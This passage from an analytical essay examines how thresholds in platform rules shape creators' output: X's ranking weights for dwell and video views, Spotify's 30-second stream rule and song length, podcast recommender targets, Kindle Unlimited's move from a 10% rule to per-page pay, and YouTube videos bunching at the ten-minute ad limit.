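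It is less clear what counts as a quality view. *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See* describes it as watching to completion, but the list of predictions that SkillsMP copied from the code gives only the name. If that description is right, the minimum length would remove the advantage that a completion label gives the shortest videos, but videos just above the minimum would keep it.

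The code also confirms that X predicts dwell in two ways, as a yes-or-no outcome and as a number of seconds. In the August 2026 weights, the yes-or-no prediction has a weight of 0.0 and each predicted second has a weight of 0.004, according to JOPR. X still has a cut-off for dwell, but the prediction based on it adds nothing directly to the score. Ten more seconds of predicted dwell add 0.04 to the score, as much as an increase of eight percentage points in the predicted chance of a like. JOPR warns against treating such comparisons as an exchange rate, because the model may rescale its predictions.

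With these weights, the minimum duration determines which of the two invented posts ranks higher. A video quality view has a weight of 0.05. The chances of a like, a reply and a half-watched video are the same as before, and the chance of a half-watched video is now used as the chance of a quality view. The user is likely to spend 20 seconds on the discussion and 12 on the joke.

| Prediction | Weight | Discussion | Joke video |
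|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| Seconds of dwell | 0.004 | 0.080 | 0.048 |
| Video quality view | 0.05 | no video | 0.025, or 0 if the video is too short |
| Score | | 0.100 | 0.118, or 0.093 if the video is too short |

If the joke lasts one second less than the minimum, it ranks below the discussion. A creator who knew the minimum could add that second and move ahead. Adding more time would not raise the quality-view term any further, but it could still raise dwell.

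The 2023 formula's slight preference for short videos is reversed by the dwell term. In the three-video example, viewers watch the 15-second video for an average of 11.8 seconds and the 300-second video for an average of 30. If X counts all of that time as dwell, the longer video's score gains 0.073 over the shorter one's, equivalent to raising the chance of a like by about 15 percentage points. The half-video label had favoured the shorter video by the equivalent of less than one percentage point. The quality-view term may offset some of the longer video's gain if it requires viewers to finish the video.

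X applies other cut-offs after adding up the score. JOPR reports that one post can move up to around the 15th or 16th place in the feed if its author has fewer than 1,000 followers and fewer than 1,000 people have seen it. This gives new posts a chance to collect the engagement the model learns from. But a post stops being eligible once it reaches 1,000 impressions, even if it has just begun to do well.

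### What outsiders can check

A published formula shows which actions count and, if it includes the weights, how much each one counts. This can correct some errors, such as the claim about 468 likes. Researchers can also use the weights in their own models. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* reconstructs the 2023 system and then tests the 2026 weights in it.

X published the September 2025 version of its code without the ranking weight values it actually used. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced this code backwards from the finished feed and found 30 ranking weights, five of them for dwell, all with a default value of 0.0. Readers of the code can therefore tell that X could reward dwell and video quality views, but not whether it did. The release also does not define the actions that Phoenix predicted, so an outsider cannot tell where a label changes from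 0 to 1.

Bekavac and Mayer found parts of the 2023 system that the 2025 feed no longer used, including references to 17 engagement weights. Anyone who assumed that all the published code was running could have mistaken an abandoned rule for a current one.

The August 2026 release filled the largest gap by including the weights. X let outside researchers try the code first, and they trained and ran Phoenix themselves, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). But a model they train is not the one X uses. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the release, reports that X withheld the numbers its own model had learned and replaced several severity cut-offs with a placeholder, 9.99. According to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, X also withheld the Grok systems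 that predict rule violations, so that spammers could not learn to avoid them.

Narayanan thinks the missing data matter more than the missing code, because two different algorithms trained on the same data usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data. An outside researcher could train two copies of Phoenix with different dwell cut-offs and compare the posts that each ranks highly. This would show how the cut-off affects rankings on the researcher's data. To learn how it affects the feed on X, the researcher would also need X's viewing logs, its trained model and the settings in use at the time.

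## Spotify's 30-second stream and the shortening of songs

Spotify, a music and podcast service, counts a play of a song as a "stream" when a listener plays it for at least 30 seconds, according to its page *How your streams are counted*. The song's length makes no difference, so 31 seconds of a ten-minute track count as much as the whole track.

Streams also determine payment, although Spotify does not pay a fixed amount per stream. Spotify's *Track monetization eligibility* explains that the company calculates a separate royalty pool for each of more than 180 markets and divides each pool in proportion to "streamshare". A track with 1% of a month's eligible streams gets 1% of that month's pool.

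Since April 2024, a recording has earned royalties on Spotify only if it had at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months. It also needs a minimum number of different listeners, which Spotify keeps secret to make cheating harder. A track with 750 streams in its first month and 500 in its second earns royalties only on the second month's 500. A track with a steady 83 streams a month never qualifies, because it gets only 996 in any 12 months.

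Tracks below this yearly minimum had earned an average of $0.03 a month, so the rule makes little difference for a single song. It matters more to someone who uploads tracks in bulk, since 10,000 such tracks would have earned about $3,600 a year. Each recording must qualify separately, so a song whose studio, live and acoustic versions have 400 streams each earns no recording royalties, even though it has 1,200 streams in total.

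Spotify's public play counter and payment rule for podcasts have different cut-offs. Since June 2026, a play has counted after 30 seconds, a threshold Spotify chose to filter out accidental starts (Spotify, *Bringing deeper insight to know and grow your audience*, 2026). When Spotify introduced podcast play counts in 2025, it kept payments tied to streams and to the advertising industry's standard of at least 60 seconds (Spotify, *Introducing a New Standard for Podcast Plays and Upgraded Creator Analytics Experience*).

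### What the recommenders learn from

Research describes several recommenders that learn from a 30-second cut-off or another yes-or-no target, although a service that pays by the 30-second stream could train its recommender on a different label. *Deriving User- and Content-specific Rewards for Contextual Bandits* (Dragone, Mehrotra and Lalmas, 2019) describes a system at a popular music streaming service that learns from the results of its own recommendations. Its reward is 1 if the user streams for at least 30 seconds and 0 otherwise. The paper explores rewards that vary by user and content instead. Thirty seconds of streaming may be weaker evidence of interest from someone who plays music in the background all day than from someone who skips quickly through new songs.

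*Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) describes a Spotify model that chose podcasts for a banner on the app's home screen. The model predicted whether a user would click on a show and listen, which in the live test meant listening for at least 30 seconds. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes a later Spotify system that chooses the mix of content types on the Home page. It also learns from a yes-or-no record of whether the user engaged.

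The payment rule has also influenced the data researchers use. *Beyond the past* (2025) analyses nearly 900 million listening events from Deezer, another streaming service, and *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025) analyses about 11 million interactions with music. Both define a listening event as at least 30 seconds of play and note that the industry uses this threshold for payment. A model trained only on such events gets no information from a 25-second play.

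If a recommender uses the same 30-second cut-off as the payment rule, an artist who keeps a listener past that point may gain both income and future recommendations. It is then hard to tell whether the payment rule or the recommender has influenced how artists write songs.

### A two-minute song and a four-minute song

The 30-second rule gives artists a reason to introduce the voice or the hook, the song's most memorable part, within the first 30 seconds. Suppose that 2% of the remaining listeners leave during each second of an instrumental introduction, and 0.5% during each second after the singing starts. If 1,000 people start a song with a 20-second introduction, 635 reach the cut-off. With a five-second introduction, 797 do, which is 26% more streams. Keeping those listeners beyond 30 seconds doesn't add to this count, although it may encourage them to return.

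The rule can also reward short songs, because more of them fit in an hour. The table compares an hour spent on two-minute songs with an hour spent on four-minute ones. The row with a constant rate of leaving assumes that people would stay for two minutes on average if the song never ended, and that they start another song of the same length as soon as they leave.

| | Two-minute songs | Four-minute songs |
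|---|---|---|
| Share of a song needed for one stream | 25% | 12.5% |
| Streams per hour if everyone finishes | 30 | 15 |
| Streams per hour if listeners leave at a constant rate | 37 | 27 |
| Streams per hour if everyone leaves just after 30 seconds | 120 | 120 |

The shorter songs get twice as many streams if everyone finishes each song, but only 37% more in the example with skipping. If people leave as soon as the stream counts, song length doesn't affect the number of streams.

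An artist benefits from these extra streams only if people spend the saved time on her own music. Suppose someone repeatedly plays a playlist of 100 four-minute songs, each by a different artist. If one artist cuts her song to two minutes, she still gets one stream each time the playlist is played. The playlist now takes 398 minutes instead of 400, so every artist on it gets about 0.5% more streams in the same listening time, and her share of the streams remains 1%.

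When people play an album from beginning to end, 20 two-minute tracks produce 20 streams in 40 minutes, while 10 four-minute tracks produce 10. The payment rule therefore gives artists less reason to shorten one song on a playlist than to divide their music into more tracks.

Because the royalty pool is shared, artists can also cancel out each other's gains from making shorter songs. If two artists each get half of the listening time in a market, but one makes two-minute songs and the other makes four-minute songs, the first gets two-thirds of their combined streams if listeners finish every song. If the second artist also switches to two-minute songs, each gets half of the streams, and neither earns more than if both made four-minute songs.

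The incentive is strongest for recordings that people leave on without listening closely. Eight hours of rain sounds produce 960 streams as 30-second tracks but 240 as two-minute tracks. Fortune (2023) reported that Spotify would require noise recordings to last at least two minutes to earn royalties from 2024. Spotify also planned to pay a fraction as much for a noise stream as for a music stream. The minimum length covers white noise, nature sounds and similar recordings, but not ordinary songs.

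### Introductions in hit songs

In *Drawing listener attention in popular music* (2017), Hubert Léveillé Gauvin, then a doctoral student in music theory at Ohio State University, studied changes in 303 US top-10 singles from 1986 to 2015. Introductions averaged about 22 seconds in the mid-1980s and 5 seconds by 2015, according to The Lantern, the university's student newspaper.

Other features changed less. *Has music streaming killed the instrumental intro?* (Crane, 2017) reports that the average tempo rose by about 8%, song titles got shorter, and the time from the first lyrics to the title fell by about 18%. Léveillé Gauvin had also expected lyrics to become more focused on the singer, but found no clear trend.

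Léveillé Gauvin explains these changes by competition for attention. When listeners can skip songs freely, a voice is one of the best ways to hold them. This explanation does not depend on the 30-second payment rule. He thinks artists use streaming mainly to advertise themselves and sell concert tickets or other products, so they would want to catch a listener's attention even if Spotify paid by the minute.

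The dates also make Spotify unlikely to be the main cause. It launched in the United States in 2011, near the end of the sample. If introductions had shortened at a steady rate, the average would already have fallen from 22 seconds to about 7 by then, and only about 14% of the decline would have come after the launch. Spotify could explain most of the change only if introductions had stayed long until 2011 and then shortened very quickly.

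One of Crane's examples suggests that this did not happen. Gotye's 2012 hit "Somebody That I Used to Know" had a 20-second introduction, which Crane describes as four times the average. If she means the average for that year, introductions had already fallen to about 5 seconds a year after Spotify's US launch. She may instead be using the average at the end of the study.

The same song shows that an artist could succeed while ignoring the supposed rule, since its hook doesn't arrive for two minutes. Maroon 5's "Sugar", Crane's example of the newer style, has a much shorter introduction than a 1987 hit by Starship and reaches its title within 40 seconds. The title may still come too late to help with a 30-second cut-off, although the voice enters well before 30 seconds.

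A sample of hits cannot show that artists in general changed how they write songs. Songs with long introductions may have remained common but stopped reaching the top 10. The charts may also have shifted from power ballads to styles with quicker openings.

### The most-streamed and least-streamed songs

Léveillé Gauvin's second study tested more directly whether attention-grabbing features, such as short introductions, help songs on Spotify. He compared the most-streamed songs on the service with the least-streamed songs by the same artists, and found no support for the prediction that these features would be more common in the popular songs.

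Comparing songs by the same artist reduces the influence of fame and musical style. A famous singer may get many streams for any song, however long its introduction. But the comparison would miss an effect if an artist used short introductions for all her songs, since her popular and unpopular songs would then have similar introductions. Record companies also promote some songs much more than others, which could hide a small effect.

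The result is stronger evidence against the claim that quick openings produce more streams than against the claim that artists believe they do, because artists could act on a mistaken belief about Spotify.

### Song length before and after streaming

Average song length began to fall around 1990, roughly two decades before streaming became common, so the 30-second stream cannot have started the decline. It could have kept the decline going or made it steeper, but a lower average in the streaming years does not prove this, because the earlier trend might have continued anyway.

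Part of the fall could come from faster music. Tempo rose by 8% in the hits Léveillé Gauvin studied. With that increase, a four-minute song with the same number of beats would last about 3 minutes and 42 seconds, a substantial reduction with no change to its structure. Artists can also add or remove verses at any tempo.

Several other explanations are consistent with a decline that began before streaming:

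- Compact discs made skipping much easier than records and tapes did, as Léveillé Gauvin points out.
- Radio stations can fit more songs and adverts into an hour if each song is short, and their listeners can change station during a slow introduction.
- If genres with shorter songs become more popular, the average falls even if no artist changes how he or she writes.

TikTok launched outside China only in 2017, so it cannot explain the early decline or any of the changes in Léveillé Gauvin's sample. It may have added to the pressure on later songs, because its users often hear a short excerpt before the whole track. Any further shortening since 2017 could reflect TikTok, the payment rule or the older trend.

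Better recommendations could also encourage faster openings, whatever the payment rule. Schnidman (2024) models a Spotify listener's choice between the current song, the next song and neither, using data from listening sessions. If u is the value of the current song and v is the value that the listener expects from the next one, the chance of listening to the current song is

eᵘ ÷ (1 + eᵘ + eᵛ).

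With u and v both at 1, the chance is 42%. If the listener expects a better next song, so that v rises to 2, the chance falls to 24%, although the current song has not changed. An artist then has to make the song more appealing to keep the same audience.

To isolate the effect of the payment rule, researchers would need a change that affected only some recordings. Spotify's two-minute minimum for noise comes close. If payment affects length, many noise tracks should have moved to just over two minutes around 2024, with no similar change in songs. This would show that uploaders of noise respond to payment rules, which seems likely, but the result might not apply to musicians, who may care more about how a song sounds. A trial that paid some musicians by the minute and others by the stream would give better evidence about songs.

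### First listens and lasting habits

Podcasts provide more direct evidence on recommendation targets, because Spotify has changed the target and measured what people then listened to. Maystre and colleagues ran a one-week experiment in 12 markets. Editors in each market picked 3 to 74 Spotify-exclusive shows, and each user got a recommendation for one show they had never played. The researchers then tracked listening to that show for 60 days.

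The control group saw the show with the highest predicted chance of a first listen. For the main treatment group, Spotify ranked shows by

chance of a first listen × (1 + expected number of later days with listening).

Suppose a user has a 6% chance of trying a celebrity interview show and, having tried it, would return on two later days on average. The same user has a 4% chance of trying a history show but would return to it on six later days on average. The control system picks the interview show, while the new system picks the history show because it scores 0.28 against the interview show's 0.18.

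For 37% of users, all the systems in the experiment picked the same show. Among the rest, the new target led to fewer first listens, but to 32% more days on which people played the recommended show and 81% more minutes in total. Average listening per active day therefore rose by about 37%. The shows people were most likely to try often differed from the ones they kept playing.

The new target still includes yes-or-no measures. A day counts as 1 if the user plays the show at all and 0 otherwise, so a two-hour session adds no more to the expected number of days than a short one. The improvement came from counting repeated use over two months instead of one immediate response. The test used a small set of shows that editors picked, so the gain could differ in Spotify's full catalogue.

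Podcast researchers have also used much higher cut-offs. *Modeling Language Usage and Listener Engagement in Podcasts* (2021) measures how often people stream for at least five minutes, and warns that its results may not hold for other measures of engagement. Thirty seconds is less than 1% of an hour-long episode, and five minutes is about 8%. The lower cut-off mainly identifies people who gave the show a chance, while reaching the higher one also depends on what the hosts do after the opening.

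Training a model differently can also help less popular podcasts more than popular ones. *Cold-Starting Podcast Ads and Promotions with Multi-Task Learning on Spotify* (2026) compares a model trained on five tasks at once to one built for promotions, in a live test across more than 180 markets. With the five-task model, streams per advert shown rose by about 7% for the most popular group of podcasts and by up to 60% for one of the less popular groups. The test does not isolate the effect of any single label.

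### Plays or subscriptions

In *Choice of Implicit Signal Matters*, Nazari and colleagues (2022) compared two targets for podcast recommendations on a platform with millions of users. They trained one model to predict plays and another to predict subscriptions. When they deployed both models, people's listening differed substantially depending on the target.

Training the model on plays also favoured some types of podcast over others. It gave too little weight to what Nazari and colleagues call users' aspirational interests, which people want to pursue even if they don't always choose them in the moment.

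Suppose 10% of users who see a comedy podcast play it and 1% subscribe, while 5% play a language course and 3% subscribe. A system that predicts plays ranks the comedy first, and one that predicts subscriptions ranks the course first. Moving the cut-off for a play from 30 to 60 seconds might still leave the comedy ahead on plays, because playing and subscribing are different decisions. People may play the comedy whenever they are tired but subscribe to the course because they hope to learn Spanish.

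A subscription is not necessarily better evidence of what benefits someone. Someone can easily subscribe to a language course and never listen to it, while regular comedy listening may be exactly what they want after work. Nazari and colleagues therefore also tested calibration, which adjusts the mix of recommendations to a person's range of interests. If someone's interests were 70% comedy and 30% education, a calibrated list of ten shows would contain about seven comedies and three educational podcasts, even if the ten shows with the highest predicted chance of a play were all comedies.

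## Payment cut-offs in Kindle Unlimited and YouTube advertising

The podcast experiments show which existing shows gain when a recommender's target changes, but not whether podcasters would then make different shows. Payment rules give better evidence on that question, although the cut-offs in this section decided what authors and video makers earned, not how their work ranked. Changes in their work are easier to trace to the rules because Amazon replaced its rule on a fixed date, and creators could pass YouTube's limit by adding a few seconds to a video.

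### One fee for 10% of a book

Kindle Unlimited is Amazon's e-book subscription service, which cost $9.99 a month in 2015. Most of its books were self-published through Amazon, according to Publishers Weekly. Until July 2015, these self-published authors earned a fee for each reader who got past 10% of a book, as Fortune (2015) and Adweek reported. Amazon set a fund each month and divided it among authors in proportion to these "qualified borrows", so the fee in a given month was the same for every book.

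A book earned its author the fee once a reader got through 10% of it, which meant 2 pages of a 20-page booklet but 30 pages of a 300-page novel. This rule favours short books, just as a label based on the share of a video watched favours short videos, because people reach a fixed share of a short item sooner.

Authors could also collect more fees by dividing a book. An author earned one fee from a reader who finished her 300-page novel, but would have earned 15 if she had published it as 15 instalments of 20 pages and the reader had finished them all. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, wrote that some writers had flooded the service with excerpts and short works, and had even published books chapter by chapter (statement reposted by the blog Published to Death, 2015).

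That description doesn't include a count of titles. Short works could also have multiplied because self-publishing made them easy to sell. A stronger test would compare the lengths of new books inside and outside Kindle Unlimited, before and after Amazon dropped the 10% rule. If the rule had kept books short, books in the service should have become longer relative to the others.

### Payment by the page

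On 1 July 2015 Amazon began to divide the fund by pages read. In its announcement, reprinted by BroadwayWorld, Amazon said authors had asked for payments that reflected the length of books and how much of them people read. A page counts only the first time a customer reads it, and only if it stays on screen long enough (Boing Boing, 2015). Each page therefore has its own small cut-off. Adding up hundreds of these comes close to a continuous measure, as do the first section's methods that use many watch-time cut-offs.

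To compare the two rules, suppose that each book has 1,000 borrowers and loses 1% of its remaining readers on every page.

| | 20-page booklet | 300-page novel |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who reach 10% of the book | 980 | 740 |
| Share of the two authors' combined pay under the 10% rule | 57% | 43% |
| Pages read in total | 18,000 | 94,100 |
| Share of their combined pay under the per-page rule | 16% | 84% |

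Dividing a book no longer increases its royalties, because 15 instalments contain the same number of pages as the whole novel. Joining short works together doesn't increase royalties by itself either. The Fussy Librarian's *Big changes on Kindle Unlimited royalties* nevertheless advised novella writers to try collections of 200 pages or more. This would help only if readers were more likely to continue to the next story in the same book than to borrow it separately.

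The Write Life's *Into Kindle Publishing?* (2015) advised authors to write longer books now, since a 200-page book that people finish earns twice as much as a 100-page one. The advantage shrinks if readers stop partway. In the example, only 5% of readers reach page 300, so extending the novel from 300 pages to 600 would add fewer than 5 pages of reading per borrower.

The change shifted income from some authors to others. J.A. Konrath, an established novelist, earned $2,892 from one book in July 2015, according to Overland's *Welcome to the jungle* (2015). Written Word Media, a book-marketing site, gives that month's rate as $0.005779 a page. If all of that income came from pages read, subscribers read about 500,000 pages. In *Kindle Unlimited Royalty Pool Will Be Paid Per Page Starting July 1*, the Authors Guild agreed that writers of longer works would benefit if people read them in full,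 but warned that entire classes of authors could lose much of their income. Illustrated children's books were an obvious case, since they have few pages however much work goes into them.

A self-published author who studied the first payments called the change "a home run for most Amazon authors" in *Rethinking Amazon's pay-per-page system*, published in the Washington Independent Review of Books. Because authors share one fund, most could gain only if a minority with many short titles had been taking a large part of it, or if Amazon also enlarged the fund.

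None of this establishes that authors wrote longer books. The rate per page fell during 2015 because pages read grew faster than the fund. Longer books could have contributed, but so could an increase in readers and authors, which is Written Word Media's explanation.

### Padding and skipped pages

Payment by the page gave authors a reason to inflate their page counts. Engadget's *Amazon will pay some authors based on how many pages you read* (2015) reported that Amazon used a normalised count based on the amount of text in a book, so that a larger font or wider spacing would not add pages. In January 2016, Amazon revised the count to deal better with spacing and other text features. According to Written Word Media, Amazon put the average change at under 5%, but some authors saw their page counts change by up to 10%.

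Amazon also capped payouts at that time. Without a cap, a single borrower could cost the fund more than the subscription brought in. At the first month's rate, a 3,000-page file would have earned $17.34 from one complete reading.

Such a file did not need a real reader. The blog Isegoria quotes a magazine report that some books on the service were gibberish and that others tricked readers into flipping to the last page so that the book would count as read. That trick seems inconsistent with a rule that pays for each page that stays on screen long enough, since a jump to the end displays only one page. It could work only if Amazon sometimes counted every page up to the furthest one a reader had reached. A 300-page book would then earn $1.73 from one jump instead of less than a cent.

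The same fraud was easier under the old rule, because reaching 10% of a book was enough. Paying by the page removed the advantage of short books but raised the payment for faking a complete reading of a long one.

### Videos just over ten minutes

YouTube's rule set a minimum video length. Kerkhof (2021) explains in *Advertising and Content Differentiation* that a creator could allow only one advertising break in a video shorter than ten minutes, but any number in a longer one. YouTube described the rule slightly differently in a 2020 notice quoted by 9to5Google, as a ban on advertising in the middle of videos below the limit. Under both descriptions, creators had more opportunity to earn from a video once it passed the ten-minute limit.

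In Digiday's *YouTube’s lowered mid-roll ad requirement may lead to shorter videos from publishers*, one publisher said that such mid-roll advertising usually raises a video's revenue by about 50%. At that rate, a video that earns $100 at nine minutes and 50 seconds would earn $150 if it lasted ten seconds longer and kept its audience. The creator would still earn more from the longer video unless the padding and extra adverts reduced its views by more than a third.

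If creators respond to a ten-minute cut-off, more videos than expected should last just over ten minutes and fewer should last just under. Economists call this excess bunching. Without the cut-off, videos lasting ten minutes and five seconds would probably be about as common as those lasting nine minutes and 55 seconds. Suppose 1,000 videos would then fall in each of two narrow ranges on either side of ten minutes. If creators stretch 200 of the shorter videos into the upper range, the counts become 800 and 1,200, which is 50% more videos just above the cut-off than just below.

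A jump alone is not proof, because some people may just like round numbers. Kerkhof, an economist at the ifo Institute in Munich, could compare the periods before and after November 2015, when YouTube launched a new tool for placing adverts that made the limit obvious. Few creators seem to have known about the limit before then. She collected nearly 1.4 million videos that 15,877 German creators had uploaded between January 2013 and January 2017. Each creator's median video length was below ten minutes before the tool's launch.

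Kerkhof measured the jump for two groups of creators, split by the median length of their videos before November 2015. She reports it as a difference in logarithms, which the table converts to percentages.

| Median length before November 2015 | Jump at ten minutes before the tool | Jump after the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Long for the sample (70th to 80th percentile) | 18% | 50% |
| Short for the sample (20th to 30th percentile) | 0.4% | 30% |

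If the two periods' estimates are independent, the increase in the first row is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the increase in the second row is only about 1.2 times its standard error. Kerkhof argues that bunching should be stronger among creators who were already near the limit, because they had less to add. The jump was larger for them after the tool was introduced, but it had grown by about the same amount in both groups on her logarithmic scale.

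The 18% jump before November 2015 is also a problem for Kerkhof's assumption that these creators had not yet noticed the limit. Some of them probably had, or preferred a round ten minutes. She partly addresses this by repeating her main analysis with only creators who had kept at least 90% of their videos under ten minutes, and the results were similar.

### Advertising or watch time

Creators had another reason to make longer videos, since YouTube had made watch time the target of its recommendations in 2012. Josh Grunberg of Whistle Sports, a video network, told Digiday that his company was trying to generate watch time because YouTube favoured it.

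Watch time cannot easily explain a jump at exactly ten minutes, because it rewards every added second watched. Kerkhof also found that the share of videos lasting 10 to 14 minutes rose after November 2015 among creators who carried adverts but not among those who didn't. Both groups could have gained from better recommendations, although creators without adverts may care less about audience size.

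Many creators whose videos passed the ten-minute limit did not use all the extra advert breaks it allowed. In a sample of 500 channels with adverts, the average number of breaks in videos of ten minutes or more rose from 0.86 to 1.04. Only about one in five of these videos had more than one break after the change. Kerkhof's results therefore concern the option to show more adverts, not the number that viewers saw.

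### Fewer mainstream videos

Kerkhof mainly wanted to know whether this option changed what videos were about. She judged this from the tags that creators attach to videos to help people find them. For each month and category, she ranked tags by the views they attracted, and called a video mainstream if it had at least one tag from the top 1%.

Comparing creators who made longer videos with those who didn't would be misleading, because people who care most about money might both lengthen their videos and choose popular subjects. Kerkhof instead relied on how close each creator already was to the limit. Someone who usually made nine-minute videos could reach ten minutes easily, while someone who made three-minute videos could not. The calculation covers 10,599 creators with adverts and has three steps:

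1. Each extra minute of median length before November 2015 made a creator 2.9 percentage points more likely to respond, meaning that the share of videos lasting 10 to 14 minutes rose by at least five points.
2. Each extra minute also lowered the chance that a video was mainstream by 0.6 points after November 2015.
3. If closeness to the limit affected subjects only by making a response more likely, the effect among those it led to respond is 0.6 ÷ 0.029, or about 20 points.

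Kerkhof's later summary, *Werbung und Themenvielfalt auf YouTube* (2024), gives the fall as 22.6 percentage points from an average of 44.8%, or about half.

Her explanation is that viewers who dislike adverts can leave a make-up tutorial for one of many others, but have fewer alternatives to a video on an unusual subject. A creator who wants to show more adverts therefore has a reason to choose less common subjects. The creators who responded also drew more of their comments from the same people, which fits this explanation. Kerkhof found little sign of a similar change in subjects among creators without adverts.

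Most of the fall in the mainstream share came from additional videos. Creators who responded uploaded about two more a month, so their share could drop sharply even if they gave up few popular subjects. The result also depends on where Kerkhof set the cut-off for mainstream tags. When she counted only the top 0.5% of tags as mainstream, the effect was much smaller and no longer statistically significant, while with the top 2% it was about a third larger.

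Among the creators in her sample, the number of different tags rose by 44% from the 15 months before the tool to the 15 months after it, but videos remained just as concentrated on the most common tags.

### Ratings and views

Among creators who responded, likes as a share of all likes and dislikes fell by about four percentage points from 91%. Padding may have made the videos worse, or creators may have been less interested in their new subjects. Viewers may also have pressed dislike because of the adverts, so the ratings cannot show which part of the experience got worse.

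Views rose over the same period, but the estimated increase was smaller and much less certain when Kerkhof allowed each creator a separate trend over time. She suggests that YouTube, which takes a share of advertising revenue, may have recommended videos with more breaks. A ranking based on watch time favours long videos, so it could have had the same effect without favouring adverts. The rise in views is therefore weak evidence that viewers preferred the longer videos.

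### From ten minutes to eight

YouTube lowered the limit to eight minutes in late July 2020, and its help page *Manage mid-roll ad breaks in long videos* still gives that figure. The old limit had led publishers to lengthen videos so that they qualified. "You can tell when a video is stretched to be eligible," one publisher told Digiday. Another described videos that ran clips for longer than necessary or replayed them at the end. Some publishers had added whole segments, which could mean hiring more performers.

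After the limit fell from ten minutes to eight, the maker of an eight-and-a-half-minute video no longer needed 90 seconds of filler to reach it, but the maker of a seven-and-a-half-minute video had a new reason to add 30 seconds. The change also raised the income from old videos without any editing. One publisher found about 500 videos between eight and ten minutes long on a single channel.

YouTube's reduction of the limit from ten minutes to eight in July 2020 is a better test of bunching than the 2015 tool, because the limit itself moved. If advertising caused the excess of videos just over ten minutes, that excess should have shrunk after the change, and a new one should have appeared just over eight minutes. A preference for round numbers would not produce the new excess. However, creators who wanted watch time might have kept their videos at ten minutes or more.

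### Responding to a cut-off that creators cannot see

In November 2015, a new tool made YouTube's ten-minute limit more visible and adverts easier to place. Nothing else about the limit changed, yet the jump among creators near it grew from 18% to 50%. A ranking cut-off is usually less visible than this limit was even before the tool, so creators would probably respond to it less precisely.

Suppose a recommender gives extra credit to videos of at least 30 seconds, as X's formula does above a minimum length, but creators know only that very short videos do badly. Some might aim for 25 seconds, others for 40 or 60. The average length could rise as much as if they had known the cut-off, but without a spike at 30 seconds, so a researcher who looked only for a spike would miss the change.

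Creators also have less control over whether a viewer stays for 20 seconds than over whether a video lasts ten minutes. Kindle Unlimited's 10% rule is a closer parallel to a label such as "watched at least half". It favoured shorter works at every length, so a response to it would appear as a general shift towards shorter books, not a cluster at a particular page count.

The size of these responses does not carry over to ranking labels. Kindle Unlimited paid the whole fee once a reader passed 10% of a book, while a watch label is usually one of several predictions in a ranking score, and more exposure may not bring in money. Even with a direct payment, Kerkhof found that the shift away from mainstream subjects came from creators with at least 1,000 subscribers. The effect was close to zero for smaller creators, probably because the extra advertising would not have covered the cost of changing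 their content.
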